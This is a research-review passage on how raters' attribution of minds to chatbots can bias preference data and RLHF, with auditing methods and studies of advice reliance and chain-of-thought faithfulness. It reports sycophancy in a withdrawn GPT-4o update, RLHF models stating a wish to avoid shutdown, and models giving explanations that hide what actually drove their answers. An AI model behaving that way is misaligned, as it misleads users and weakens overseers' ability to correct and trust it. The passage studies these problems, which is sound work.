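A modern version of the experiment would be easy to run. After the same conversation, one group would rate the chatbot when it asked "How did I do?", a second would give its ratings to a different chatbot, and a third would fill in a plain form. Half of each group would be told that the first chatbot could see their answers, and half that it couldn't. This would deal with the problem of connected computers. Until someone runs the experiment, there is some reason to collect ratings on a separate page, but no good estimate of how much difference that makes.

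### Raters who know that they are rating an AI

Paid raters generally know that a model wrote what they are reading. If this knowledge lowers every score by the same amount, the reduction cancels out when they compare two AI replies, just as a rater's tendency to score generously does.

Knowing the source could still change which reply wins if it changes c, the weight the rater gives to warmth in the earlier equation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain reply is worth 5.0 and a sympathetic one 4.8 before its warmth counts. A rater who thinks a person wrote them might add 0.4 for the sympathy, so the sympathetic reply wins with 5.2. A rater who knows an AI wrote them might add only 0.1, so it loses with 4.9.

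Rubin's finding that the label mattered most for replies about feeling and caring suggests that c changes in this way. The physician experiment is weak evidence against this, because the chatbot's more reassuring replies gained about as much from the physician label as the physicians' own replies did. Neither experiment included a choice between two AI replies that differed only in sympathy, so we don't yet know how many preference ratings this would flip.

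Whether a programme should hide the source from its raters depends on what the patients will know and what is being rated. If the clinic's patients will know that they are talking to a chatbot, raters who also know are better stand-ins for them, and blind raters would probably overestimate how comforting the patients will find its sympathy. If the clinic instead sends the chatbot's drafts under a physician's name, raters who see an AI label would underestimate how comforting the patients will find them. Raters checking whether the Levaquin dose is correct don't need the label in either case, so hiding it does no harm.

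## Finding the distortion in a preference dataset and tracing it into training

Developers can check whether replies with mind cues won more often than their quality explains in an existing preference dataset, even though they can't change what the raters believed about the chatbot. A mind cue is anything in a reply that might lead a reader to think the chatbot has a mind, such as "it makes me sad to hear that".

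### A choice model with a term for mind cues

Most developers fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the better reply usually wins but not always. If q_A and q_B are the qualities of two replies, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B)).

This is the logistic function of the difference in quality. Replies of equal quality each win half the time, a reply that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. To allow for mind cues, we can add a term b:

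P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B + b)).

Here b is the advantage A gets from having more mind cues than B, in the same units as quality. It replaces c(x_A − x_B), the term for a single rater's response to warmth in the earlier equation.

Suppose that the two replies are equally good and b = 0.2. The reply with the cue then wins

1 / (1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 55%

of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of telling 55% apart from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly 780 comparisons. If b is only 0.1, the cue wins 52.5% of the time and the auditor needs about 3,100. Both figures assume that the comparisons are independent. If 20 raters supply all of them, each rater's choices will resemble one another, so the auditor will need more.

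A positive b doesn't show why raters prefer responses with the cue. They might believe that the chatbot cares about the user, or they might just find the sentence pleasant to read without attributing a mind to the chatbot.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes the standard way to train a reward model on such choices, which is to adjust the model's scores until the raters' choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters prefer the reply with a cue in 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal replies, the best fit is a score gap of log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. With enough data, the reward model therefore adds about 0.2 to the score of any reply with the cue.

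Checking whether raters agree won't reveal a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters whose judgment shifts under stress. They have not yet tested whether stress has this effect, but the point applies equally to raters who share a tendency to see minds in chatbots.

### From 55% of comparisons to 88% of replies

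The developer next trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. To stop the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, the developer usually subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − τ × (distance from the original model),

where τ (tau) is the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study how training changes a model's behaviour. The trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to

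(its original probability) × e^(reward / τ).

Suppose that τ = 0.1 and that replies with a mind cue score 0.2 higher than otherwise identical replies without it, which corresponds to raters preferring the cue in 55% of comparisons. Training multiplies the odds of the cue by e^(0.2 / 0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4. If the original model used the cue half the time, the odds go from 1 to 7.4, and the trained model uses it in 7.4 / 8.4 ≈ 88% of its replies.

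The result depends heavily on the penalty and on how common the cue was before training. The table gives the share of replies with the cue after training, again for a reward gap of 0.2.

| Share before training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| 10% | 45% | 23% | 14% |
| 1% | 7% | 3% | 1.5% |

These calculations make several assumptions:

- Replies with and without the cue have the same rewards apart from the 0.2.
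- The reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, which would take unlimited data.
- Training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, developers often stop before then.
- The developer leaves the reward scores on their original scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.
- No other reward signal pushes against the cue.

The 88% is therefore an illustration of how amplification works and shouldn't be taken as a forecast for any real chatbot.

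Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's false beliefs. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased, agreement rose on the questions where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others. They didn't test mind cues, but an auditor could use the same procedure to do so.

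Their analysis also shows that counting wins can mislead an auditor about the direction of the bias. What matters for a given prompt is the average of the log-odds across pairs. Suppose that in 90% of pairs a mild cue wins 56% of the time, and in the other 10% the chatbot claims to be heartbroken and wins only 5% of the time. Replies with a cue win about 51% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are

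0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × (−2.94) ≈ −0.08,

so the reward model would score replies with cues slightly lower on average. An auditor should therefore look separately at mild and extreme cues.

### Rewriting replies in pairs

To estimate b, an auditor needs pairs of replies that differ only in the cue. One reply about Levaquin might read "The usual dose depends on the type of infection", and its partner "I'm glad to say the usual dose depends on the type of infection". A language model can produce thousands of pairs, but it tends to change other things besides the cue.

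*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem by having a language model rewrite replies to reverse their sentiment, then rewrite them again to restore it. The sentiment returned, but the reward model's scores did not return to their original values, because the rewriting had also made other changes that affected the scores, such as correcting typos.

Their solution is to compare two rewritten texts and leave the original out. For a reply y without the cue, the auditor has the language model add the cue, then has it remove the cue from the result, and calculates

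R(add(y)) − R(remove(add(y))),

where R is the reward model's score. Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so both should have had their typos corrected, and the effect of the corrections cancels out. For a reply that already has the cue, the auditor removes it first and then puts it back.

The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that these change the score by the same amount whether or not the cue is present. Mind cues could easily break the first assumption. Adding sympathy usually makes a reply longer and removing it makes the reply shorter, so the difference in length doesn't cancel. The rewriter's instructions should require equal length, and the auditor should check the finished pairs for differences in length, facts and agreement with the user. Reber and colleagues also warn that adding an attribute to replies that lack it can have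 a different effect from removing it from replies that have it, so the auditor should report both effects.

Giving the same pairs to human raters and to the reward model is worthwhile because their preferences can be quite different. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of rewriting to exaggerate five features of replies: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The features had a weak negative correlation with the human choices (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive one with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

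Jargon shows how a small bias in the data may grow during training. In a sample of the reward models' training data, replies with jargon won 54.4% of the time against replies without it, close to the 55% in the worked example. Yet on the rewritten jargon pairs, the trained reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The rewritten replies contained exaggerated jargon, which may partly explain the gap. Even so, an auditor who tests only the raters could miss a much larger bias in the reward model.

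Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the reward models by training them further on pairs in which the exaggerated reply was marked as the worse one. Average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. A developer could try the same with mind cues, but should first check that people don't want them. If they do, the correction would train the reward model to ignore a real preference.

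### Regression on the existing comparisons

Rewritten pairs show how people respond to a cue in texts made for the purpose. To find out whether the cue affected the comparisons a developer has already collected, an auditor can run a logistic regression on them. For each pair, the auditor measures how much the replies differ on each feature and fits

log-odds that A wins = b × (difference in cue) + d × (difference in length) + a × (difference in agreement) + other differences.

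The estimate of b then describes the effect of the cue when two replies are equally long and agree with the user equally. The auditor could measure the cue with HumT for tone, or have a language model judge which reply expresses more emotion or makes more claims about the chatbot's inner life.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that does something similar for a long list of traits. A language model picks the reply that shows more of each trait, and the software calculates how often those picks match the raters' choices. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the trait doesn't help predict the choices. In general data from Chatbot Arena, raters most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Factual correctness scored 0.11. Findeis and colleagues point out that these scores are correlations and don't show what the raters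 intended to reward.

Controlling for length is essential if raters like long replies, but it can also hide part of a real effect. Expressing sympathy makes a reply longer, and some raters may prefer the longer reply because of the sympathy. The auditor should report b with and without each control. If b disappears when length enters the regression, the cue probably matters less than the extra text, although the regression can't prove this. Agreement is similarly hard to separate from warmth in datasets where nearly all the warm replies also take the user's side, because too few pairs contain one without the other.

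### Connecting the cue to what raters believe

Neither the rewritten pairs nor the regression involves the raters' beliefs, so the auditor also needs a separate measure of how much mind each rater sees in the chatbot, using the attribution scales described earlier. If m is a rater's score on such a scale, the auditor can let the effect of the cue depend on it:

b = b₀ + b₁m.

If b₁ is close to zero, raters who see no mind in the chatbot prefer the cue about as much as raters who do, so mind attribution probably isn't why they prefer it. If b₁ is positive, mind attribution is a plausible explanation, but people who see minds in chatbots may also like warm writing from any source.

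Many researchers would next use mediation analysis, which divides a cue's effect into the part that goes through an intermediate variable, here the mind score, and the part that doesn't. The usual method estimates how much the cue raises the mind score and how much ratings rise with the mind score among people who saw the same version, then multiplies the two. Even if the researchers assign the cue at random, they don't assign the mind scores, so anything that raises both mind scores and ratings can produce a false result.

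Suppose a sympathetic sentence makes people like a reply one point more, and each point of liking adds half a point to both their rating and their mind score. The mind score has no effect on the rating. Among raters who read the same version, half of the variation in mind scores comes from liking and half is random. An analysis that doesn't measure liking will find that the sentence raises mind scores by 0.5 and that, within each version, ratings rise by 0.5 for each additional point of mind score. Multiplying these gives an estimated effect through mind attribution of 0.25. The sentence's total effect on ratings is 0.5, so the analysis wrongly attributes half of it to mind attribution when all of it comes from liking.

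A better test varies the cue and the belief separately. Every rater sees the same rewritten pairs, but the programme randomly assigns each rater one of the two descriptions suggested earlier, "understands and cares" or "predicts text". If mind attribution makes the cue attractive, b should be larger among raters given the first description. This test needs more data than a simple estimate of b. Detecting a difference between 50% in one group and 55% in the other, with the same power as before, takes nearly 1,600 comparisons per group.

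### What raters say they value

Asking raters what they care about would be much less work than any of this. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (October 2026) checked how well such answers match people's ratings in PRISM, one of the datasets in the HumT analysis. Before talking to any chatbot, PRISM participants had rated how important it was to them that an AI be factual, creative, safe, helpful and so on. They then rated replies from up to four models to the same opening message. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 replies from 21 models.

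Chen and colleagues calculated 12 features from the text of each reply. Seven were meant to match qualities in the survey, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, and the survey hadn't mentioned the other five. They then used a regression to compare replies to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen. The table gives the change in a reply's rating, on a scale from 1 to 100, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

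| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association, and nobody had asked participants about it. Their stated priorities also poorly predicted which features they rewarded. There was no clear evidence that people who valued a quality more gave more weight to the matching feature. The seven interactions between stated priorities and matching features averaged 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

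Participants who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. They therefore seem to have rewarded the qualities they said they valued, but their perceptions of those qualities depended on features such as length. Longer replies, for instance, seemed more factual. A rater who sincerely says "I only care about accuracy" may still reward a mind cue if it makes a reply seem more accurate.

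Specific questions might work better than general ones. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their other conversations, including later ones. By analogy, asking raters whether they want a chatbot to say it is sorry would probably be more informative than asking whether they value empathy. Nobody has tested this on mind cues, and the PRISM survey didn't ask about warmth or human-likeness.

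The finding on refusals and disclaimers is the closest the analysis comes to mind attribution. Its phrase list combines disclaimers, such as "as an AI" and statements that the chatbot has no feelings, with refusals such as "I cannot help". Raters may have disliked being reminded that they were talking to a machine, or they may just have wanted an answer. The refusals could also affect the earlier finding that preferred replies sounded slightly less human. "I'm sorry, but I can't help" contains an apology and first-person pronouns, which HumT tends to score as human-like, so some of the apparent dislike of a human tone may be a dislike of refusals.

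The analysis also shows that one person's response to a feature is hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues found good evidence that people differ consistently in how much they reward length. But participants had a median of only six conversations, and estimates from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with estimates from the other half (0.02 on average). Estimating c for each rater, as suggested earlier, will require far more ratings per person than PRISM has, though professional raters may well provide enough.

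All of these results are correlational, and the replies came from models available in late 2023.

### What happened to trained models

If mind attribution affects ratings and training amplifies the effect, finished models should show it. Three findings are sometimes relevant to this argument, but none includes a measure of how much mind the raters attributed to the chatbot.

The oldest result comes from Perez and colleagues (2022), who gave language models many questionnaire-style tests. According to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), models with more RLHF training more often stated a preference for avoiding shutdown, and larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals. This may be because raters rewarded replies in which the model spoke like a person, and people generally don't want to be switched off,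 but that is only a suspicion. Models also learn from a great deal of human writing in which characters want to survive, and training might bring out that pattern for other reasons. A questionnaire answer also doesn't show that a model has a motive to stay on, or that it would act on one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began restoring the previous version on April 28. (This was separate from the later retirement of GPT-4o itself.)

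Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it can favour agreeable replies. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

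The incident is good evidence that a reward signal can favour agreement and that user satisfaction won't necessarily reveal the problem. OpenAI didn't show or suggest that mind attribution played any part. Users give thumbs-up ratings to replies to their own messages, so they may have been rewarding a chatbot that seemed to be on their side, or they may have liked hearing that they were right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief expressed in the message. This could happen without anyone seeing a mind in the chatbot.

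The third finding concerns safety training, which works the opposite way. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, studied how it affects models' claims to have minds. In each of three fairly small models from Meta and Google, they found the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing it largely stops the model from refusing requests. They then asked the models, with and without this direction, to what extent various things have minds.

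Without safety training, the models attributed more consciousness, agency and feeling to themselves, and rated chatbots about two points higher for having a mind on a scale from 0 to 10. They did no better or worse on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. Safety training apparently suppressed the models' claims to have a mind without harming their ability to reason about minds. It also made them attribute less mind to animals than people do.

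In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), the models' average scores for their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77 when the researchers removed the direction. Their average scores for human minds rose only from 7.00 to 7.57, which wasn't significant. A model that no longer refuses requests might just say yes more often, but the smaller rise for human minds makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

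Kim and colleagues didn't study raters, and the experiments don't show which part of the models' training suppressed the claims. Developers often discourage such claims deliberately, so the result can't show what raters would have rewarded without that influence. The suppression also makes an audit harder. If a model claims to have feelings in only 1% of its replies, a dataset of its replies will contain few comparisons in which only one reply makes the claim. An auditor could miss even a large b in such a dataset and would therefore have to write the missing pairs.

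## Judging a chatbot's advice and explanations

Once a chatbot is in use, people like the clinic's patient judge its advice and explanations. Researchers can test advice fairly directly by recording whether people follow it and whether it was correct. Explanations are harder to test because researchers must first find out what produced the answer.

### Advice about country populations

Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 people about ChatGPT's mental capacities and also gave them an advice task. Participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice came from people in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy. The advice was right 62% of the time, and participants' first answers 63%.

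The advice contradicted participants on 39% of questions, and they switched in 58% of those cases. Switching measures reliance, because it records what people did with the advice. The researchers estimated how it varied with participants' ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence (I) and experience (E), both on scales from 1 to 100:

percentage of disagreements in which the participant switched = baseline + 0.31I − 1.04E + 0.01IE.

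People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took its advice more often (95% confidence interval for the coefficient, 0.15 to 0.46), and people who saw more feeling in it took its advice less often (−2.04 to −0.04).

At average scores, the effects of experience and intelligence are similar in size, although the experience coefficient is about three times as large. The formula multiplies I and E in its last term, so −1.04 appears to be the effect of experience for someone who sees no intelligence in ChatGPT. At the average intelligence score of 59, the effect of experience is about −1.04 + 0.01 × 59 = −0.45. At the average experience score of 12, the effect of intelligence is about 0.31 + 0.01 × 12 = 0.43. Both results are rough because the 0.01 is rounded. Ten extra points of intelligence therefore go with about four more switches per hundred disagreements, and ten extra points of experience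 with four or five fewer.

Ratings of consciousness had a slight negative correlation with switching (−0.10), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive correlation. But the same ratings correlated positively with how much people said they trusted ChatGPT's advice, both on the task (0.11) and in general (0.25). Although stated trust on the task correlated with switching (0.58), an auditor who used only a trust questionnaire could wrongly conclude that people who see consciousness in a chatbot rely on it more.

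Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, which would make it a poor source of facts. They add that a capacity for emotion might count in a chatbot's favour on subjects such as relationships, but they didn't test this.

The main limitation is that they measured these attributions instead of assigning them at random. Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT may both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice, even if the rating has no effect on the decision. Researchers could test for an effect by randomly varying how they present a chatbot. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) showed that this changes the mental capacities people attribute to it.

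The experiment also can't show whether anyone relied on ChatGPT too much. Each question had two possible answers, and the advice was about as accurate as the participants, so when a participant and ChatGPT disagreed, ChatGPT was right about half the time. Switching to its answer therefore left participants' accuracy at 63%. The people who saw intelligence in ChatGPT would have scored higher than the others if the advice had been better, and lower if it had been worse.

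### A voice and the word "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) assigned human-like cues at random. They had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, including one about the dosage of Levaquin. Everyone received the same answers, but a computer-generated voice also read them aloud to about half the participants. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

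The voice raised anthropomorphism scores, which added up five ratings of qualities such as awareness and realism, by at most about 0.7 points out of a possible 25. It also raised ratings of the answers' accuracy, though less so for medication and careers. Since the answers were identical, the voice biased those ratings, but it may have done so by holding people's attention or sounding professional rather than by making them attribute a mind to the system. The voice had no overall effect on how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere.

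The system's use of "I" had no overall effect on any of these measures, including anthropomorphism, but it did affect ratings for two of the five topics. With "I", people rated the medication answers as more accurate and less risky, and the career answers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on drugs but made its career advice sound subjective. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so a designer should wait for a replication before acting on it.

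People with higher anthropomorphism scores also found the system more trustworthy, even though neither cue changed how trustworthy people found it. One of the five ratings in the anthropomorphism score was competence, and people tend to trust a system they consider competent. Researchers who find a correlation between anthropomorphism and trust should check whether a question about competence is producing it.

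In a later analysis, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, compared four generations. Participants aged 18 to 26 anthropomorphised the system least, trusted it least and gave its answers the lowest accuracy ratings. The voice had about the same effect at every age. This isn't independent support for the 2024 results, because the researchers reanalysed 1,485 of the same participants. (An earlier abstract of the work, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, gives the number as 1,530.)

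The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found the opposite age pattern, with younger people believing more strongly that AI is conscious. But the two teams asked different questions, and young people may well find a synthetic voice unconvincing and still think that AI could be conscious.

### When the chatbot expresses doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied safety training.) Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for four. In two of the groups, a random half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonally for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems").

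| Condition | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal doubt changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. Neither measure differed significantly between the two kinds of doubt, so these results don't show that the word "I" made the difference. Within each group, agreement was lower for doubtful answers than for confident ones, and the drop was larger with impersonal doubt (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with first-person doubt (from 79.5% to 73.4%), where it wasn't significant.

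Participants rated the AI at about 3 out of 5 for anthropomorphism in every condition, so doubt changed how much they relied on the AI without detectably changing how human it seemed. One participant did call the AI "he", writing that when it seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time", though the pronoun may be only a habit of speech.

Doubt helped partly because the AI was so often wrong. The system expressed it at random, so it carried no information about which answers to distrust. In the first-person group, doubt lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). If those effects stayed the same for an AI that is right with probability p, random doubt would improve accuracy only while

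8.4(1 − p) > 3.0p,

which means p below about 74%. The estimates come from an exploratory analysis, so the threshold is rough. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would need to express doubt mainly about its wrong answers.

How much doubt a chatbot expresses probably affects people's reliance on its answers more than whether it uses "I". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time for both the personal opening "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and the impersonal "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". The rate was 92% for both "I'm completely sure it's" and "With high certainty it's".

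### Why displayed reasoning resembles a report of thought

Many recent models generate reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. It contains phrases such as "Okay, let's see" and "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". It is natural to read these as signs of someone working through a problem, as they would be if a person wrote them. Freire and colleagues call this response linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. People normally encounter fluent, self-referring language only when someone is thinking, so the language alone can suggest a thinker, even to a reader who knows a computer produced it.

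Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, because the model generates each new word from the text before it, but an explanation that the user requests afterwards can't. That explanation may correctly describe how the model reached its answer, but the model can also generate it from the reasons people usually give for such answers. A user who reads "I lowered the dose because of your kidneys" can't tell from the wording which of these happened.

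Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted short pieces of reasoning into the chains of thought of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the models' answers. But when the researchers asked the models to explain the changed answers, more than 90% of the explanations left out the influence of the most extreme insertions. The models instead gave unrelated reasons that sounded respectable.

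Other researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a result that reasoning models mention their reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's chain of thought can omit a hint that influenced the answer and still contribute to that answer, and that other tests can detect this contribution. For example, researchers can replace the reasoning with dots and see whether the answer changes. Auditors should therefore distinguish an incomplete explanation, which omits something that influenced the answer, from a false one, which cites something that didn't.

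Attributing a human mind to a chatbot doesn't justify taking its explanations at face value, because people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their decisions.

### Finding the steps that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people understand displayed reasoning. They took reasoning text from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school maths problems. For a chosen sentence, they deleted each earlier sentence in turn, left the others in place, and had the model generate the chosen sentence again. If its meaning changed, the chosen sentence depended on the deleted one. They fixed the models' settings so that the output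 couldn't vary by chance.

Eighty people, all with university degrees, then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they saw the reasoning up to the chosen sentence and had to pick which of four earlier sentences would, if missing, change the chosen sentence. They even saw how the changed sentence would begin. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Answers | Correct |
|---|---|
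| All answers | 29.0% |
| Questions about DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% |
| Questions about Qwen-3 | 20.9% |
| Most popular choice, where at least half of participants agreed | 40% |

(The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 42%.) Nobody scored above 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. At least half of the participants agreed on 25 of the 50 questions, so the 40% figure corresponds to only ten correct shared answers. Agreement among auditors is therefore weak evidence that they have understood a model's reasoning. The gap between the two models may partly reflect which questions were asked, since there were only about 25 for each model.

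In one test question, a model works out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Readers have to identify which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model instead wrote about what it should find first. Most readers would probably choose an earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem, including the 60 metres.

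The obvious choice is wrong because the problem also contains the 60 metres, so the model still has the number when the repetition is deleted. Although deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed what the model wrote next, this doesn't show that it would have changed the final answer of 540 metres. People who do badly on this test may still understand roughly how the model solved the problem, but they can't predict which sentences the text depends on. An auditor needs that ability to judge from the text alone whether a stated reason had any effect.

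Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured importance by the effect on the final answer, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, had it continue from that point 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from a point one step later. The importance of the step is

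(share reaching the answer with the step) − (share reaching it without the step).

In one geometry problem, the model generated two sentences that look almost the same, each suggesting that it might have made an error. The first had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign in a point's position, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues asked language models, not people, to pick out the important steps. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. A model trained specifically for the task came close to that limit when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but fell far short when the answer was right. If even specially trained models can't identify the important steps from the text, the participants in the experiment by Levy and colleagues probably weren't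 just being careless. Both studies used maths problems, so they don't show how well people would do with a chain of thought about a drug dose.

In correct answers from one small model, however, steps that dealt with uncertainty were among the types most likely to matter. Readers would therefore be wrong to ignore every "wait" and "hmm", though they would also be wrong to take them all as evidence of thought.

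### Reasoning that people can't read well still persuades them

People are also more likely to accept a chatbot's answer when they can see its reasoning. *Watching AI Think*, described earlier, found that visible reasoning changed people's impression of a chatbot. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) measured how seeing the reasoning affected people's final decisions. In one phase, participants had information about personality fit and were told that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Without the extra information, agreement rose from 88.7% to 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning.

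These increases are modest, and agreeing more after reading a good argument is sometimes sensible. The result is more worrying when people have information the AI lacks, because its reasoning can't have accounted for it. The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference, so shortening it might not help. The experiment doesn't show whether mind attribution caused the increase. People may have pictured a colleague thinking aloud, or they may just have found the arguments in the reasoning convincing.

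Asking users whether an explanation helped them won't reveal this problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study that asks participants whether the AI's reasoning helped them understand how it reached its answer. A yes shows that they felt they understood. Levy's participants could have felt this and still chosen the wrong sentence. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even when reasoning is faithful, users can be unable to find an error in it. Showing patients the chatbot's reasoning could easily make them more confident without making them safer, so a clinic that does this should measure whether they catch more wrong doses.

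### When it helps to treat a chatbot as having goals

An auditor need not avoid mental language altogether. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict the behaviour of some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals, which he called the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess computer will play better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by thinking about its circuits. This assumption can be useful whether or not the computer literally wants anything.

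According to Anthropic's 2026 persona selection account, a language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and further training makes one of them, the assistant, its usual role. If so, asking what such a character would do is a reasonable way to predict what the chatbot will do. Someone who describes the chatbot only as a text predictor may be correct but still unable to predict what it will say to an angry patient.

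There is also some evidence that people and models get the same kinds of questions wrong. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people got 71% of everyday reasoning questions right on average, and one model's performance across categories of question correlated with theirs at 0.89. Imagining where a person would fail should therefore be a fairly good way to predict where the model would fail on these questions. But the study didn't test whether describing the model in mental terms improves predictions, and the same correlation could arise if people and the model both rely on familiar patterns.

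Mental language is most useful to people judging a chatbot's explanations when it gives them predictions to test. An auditor who suspects that a clinic's chatbot "wants to please" can predict that its recommended dose will move towards whatever dose the patient mentions, then check by changing the dose in the question. Describing the chatbot as a program that multiplies matrices is accurate but suggests no such test.

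The same language misleads when the auditor treats it as evidence of what caused a particular answer. If the assistant character is a careful pharmacist, an auditor taking the intentional stance would predict that the chatbot will mention the kidneys, as a careful pharmacist would. That prediction will be right even if the kidneys had no effect on the dose the chatbot gave. A plausible explanation therefore reveals less about what produced the answer as the chatbot gets better at playing the part. Levy's participants had the same trouble when they tried to predict how one sentence affected another, because what they knew about how people argue, which they presumably applied, barely helped.

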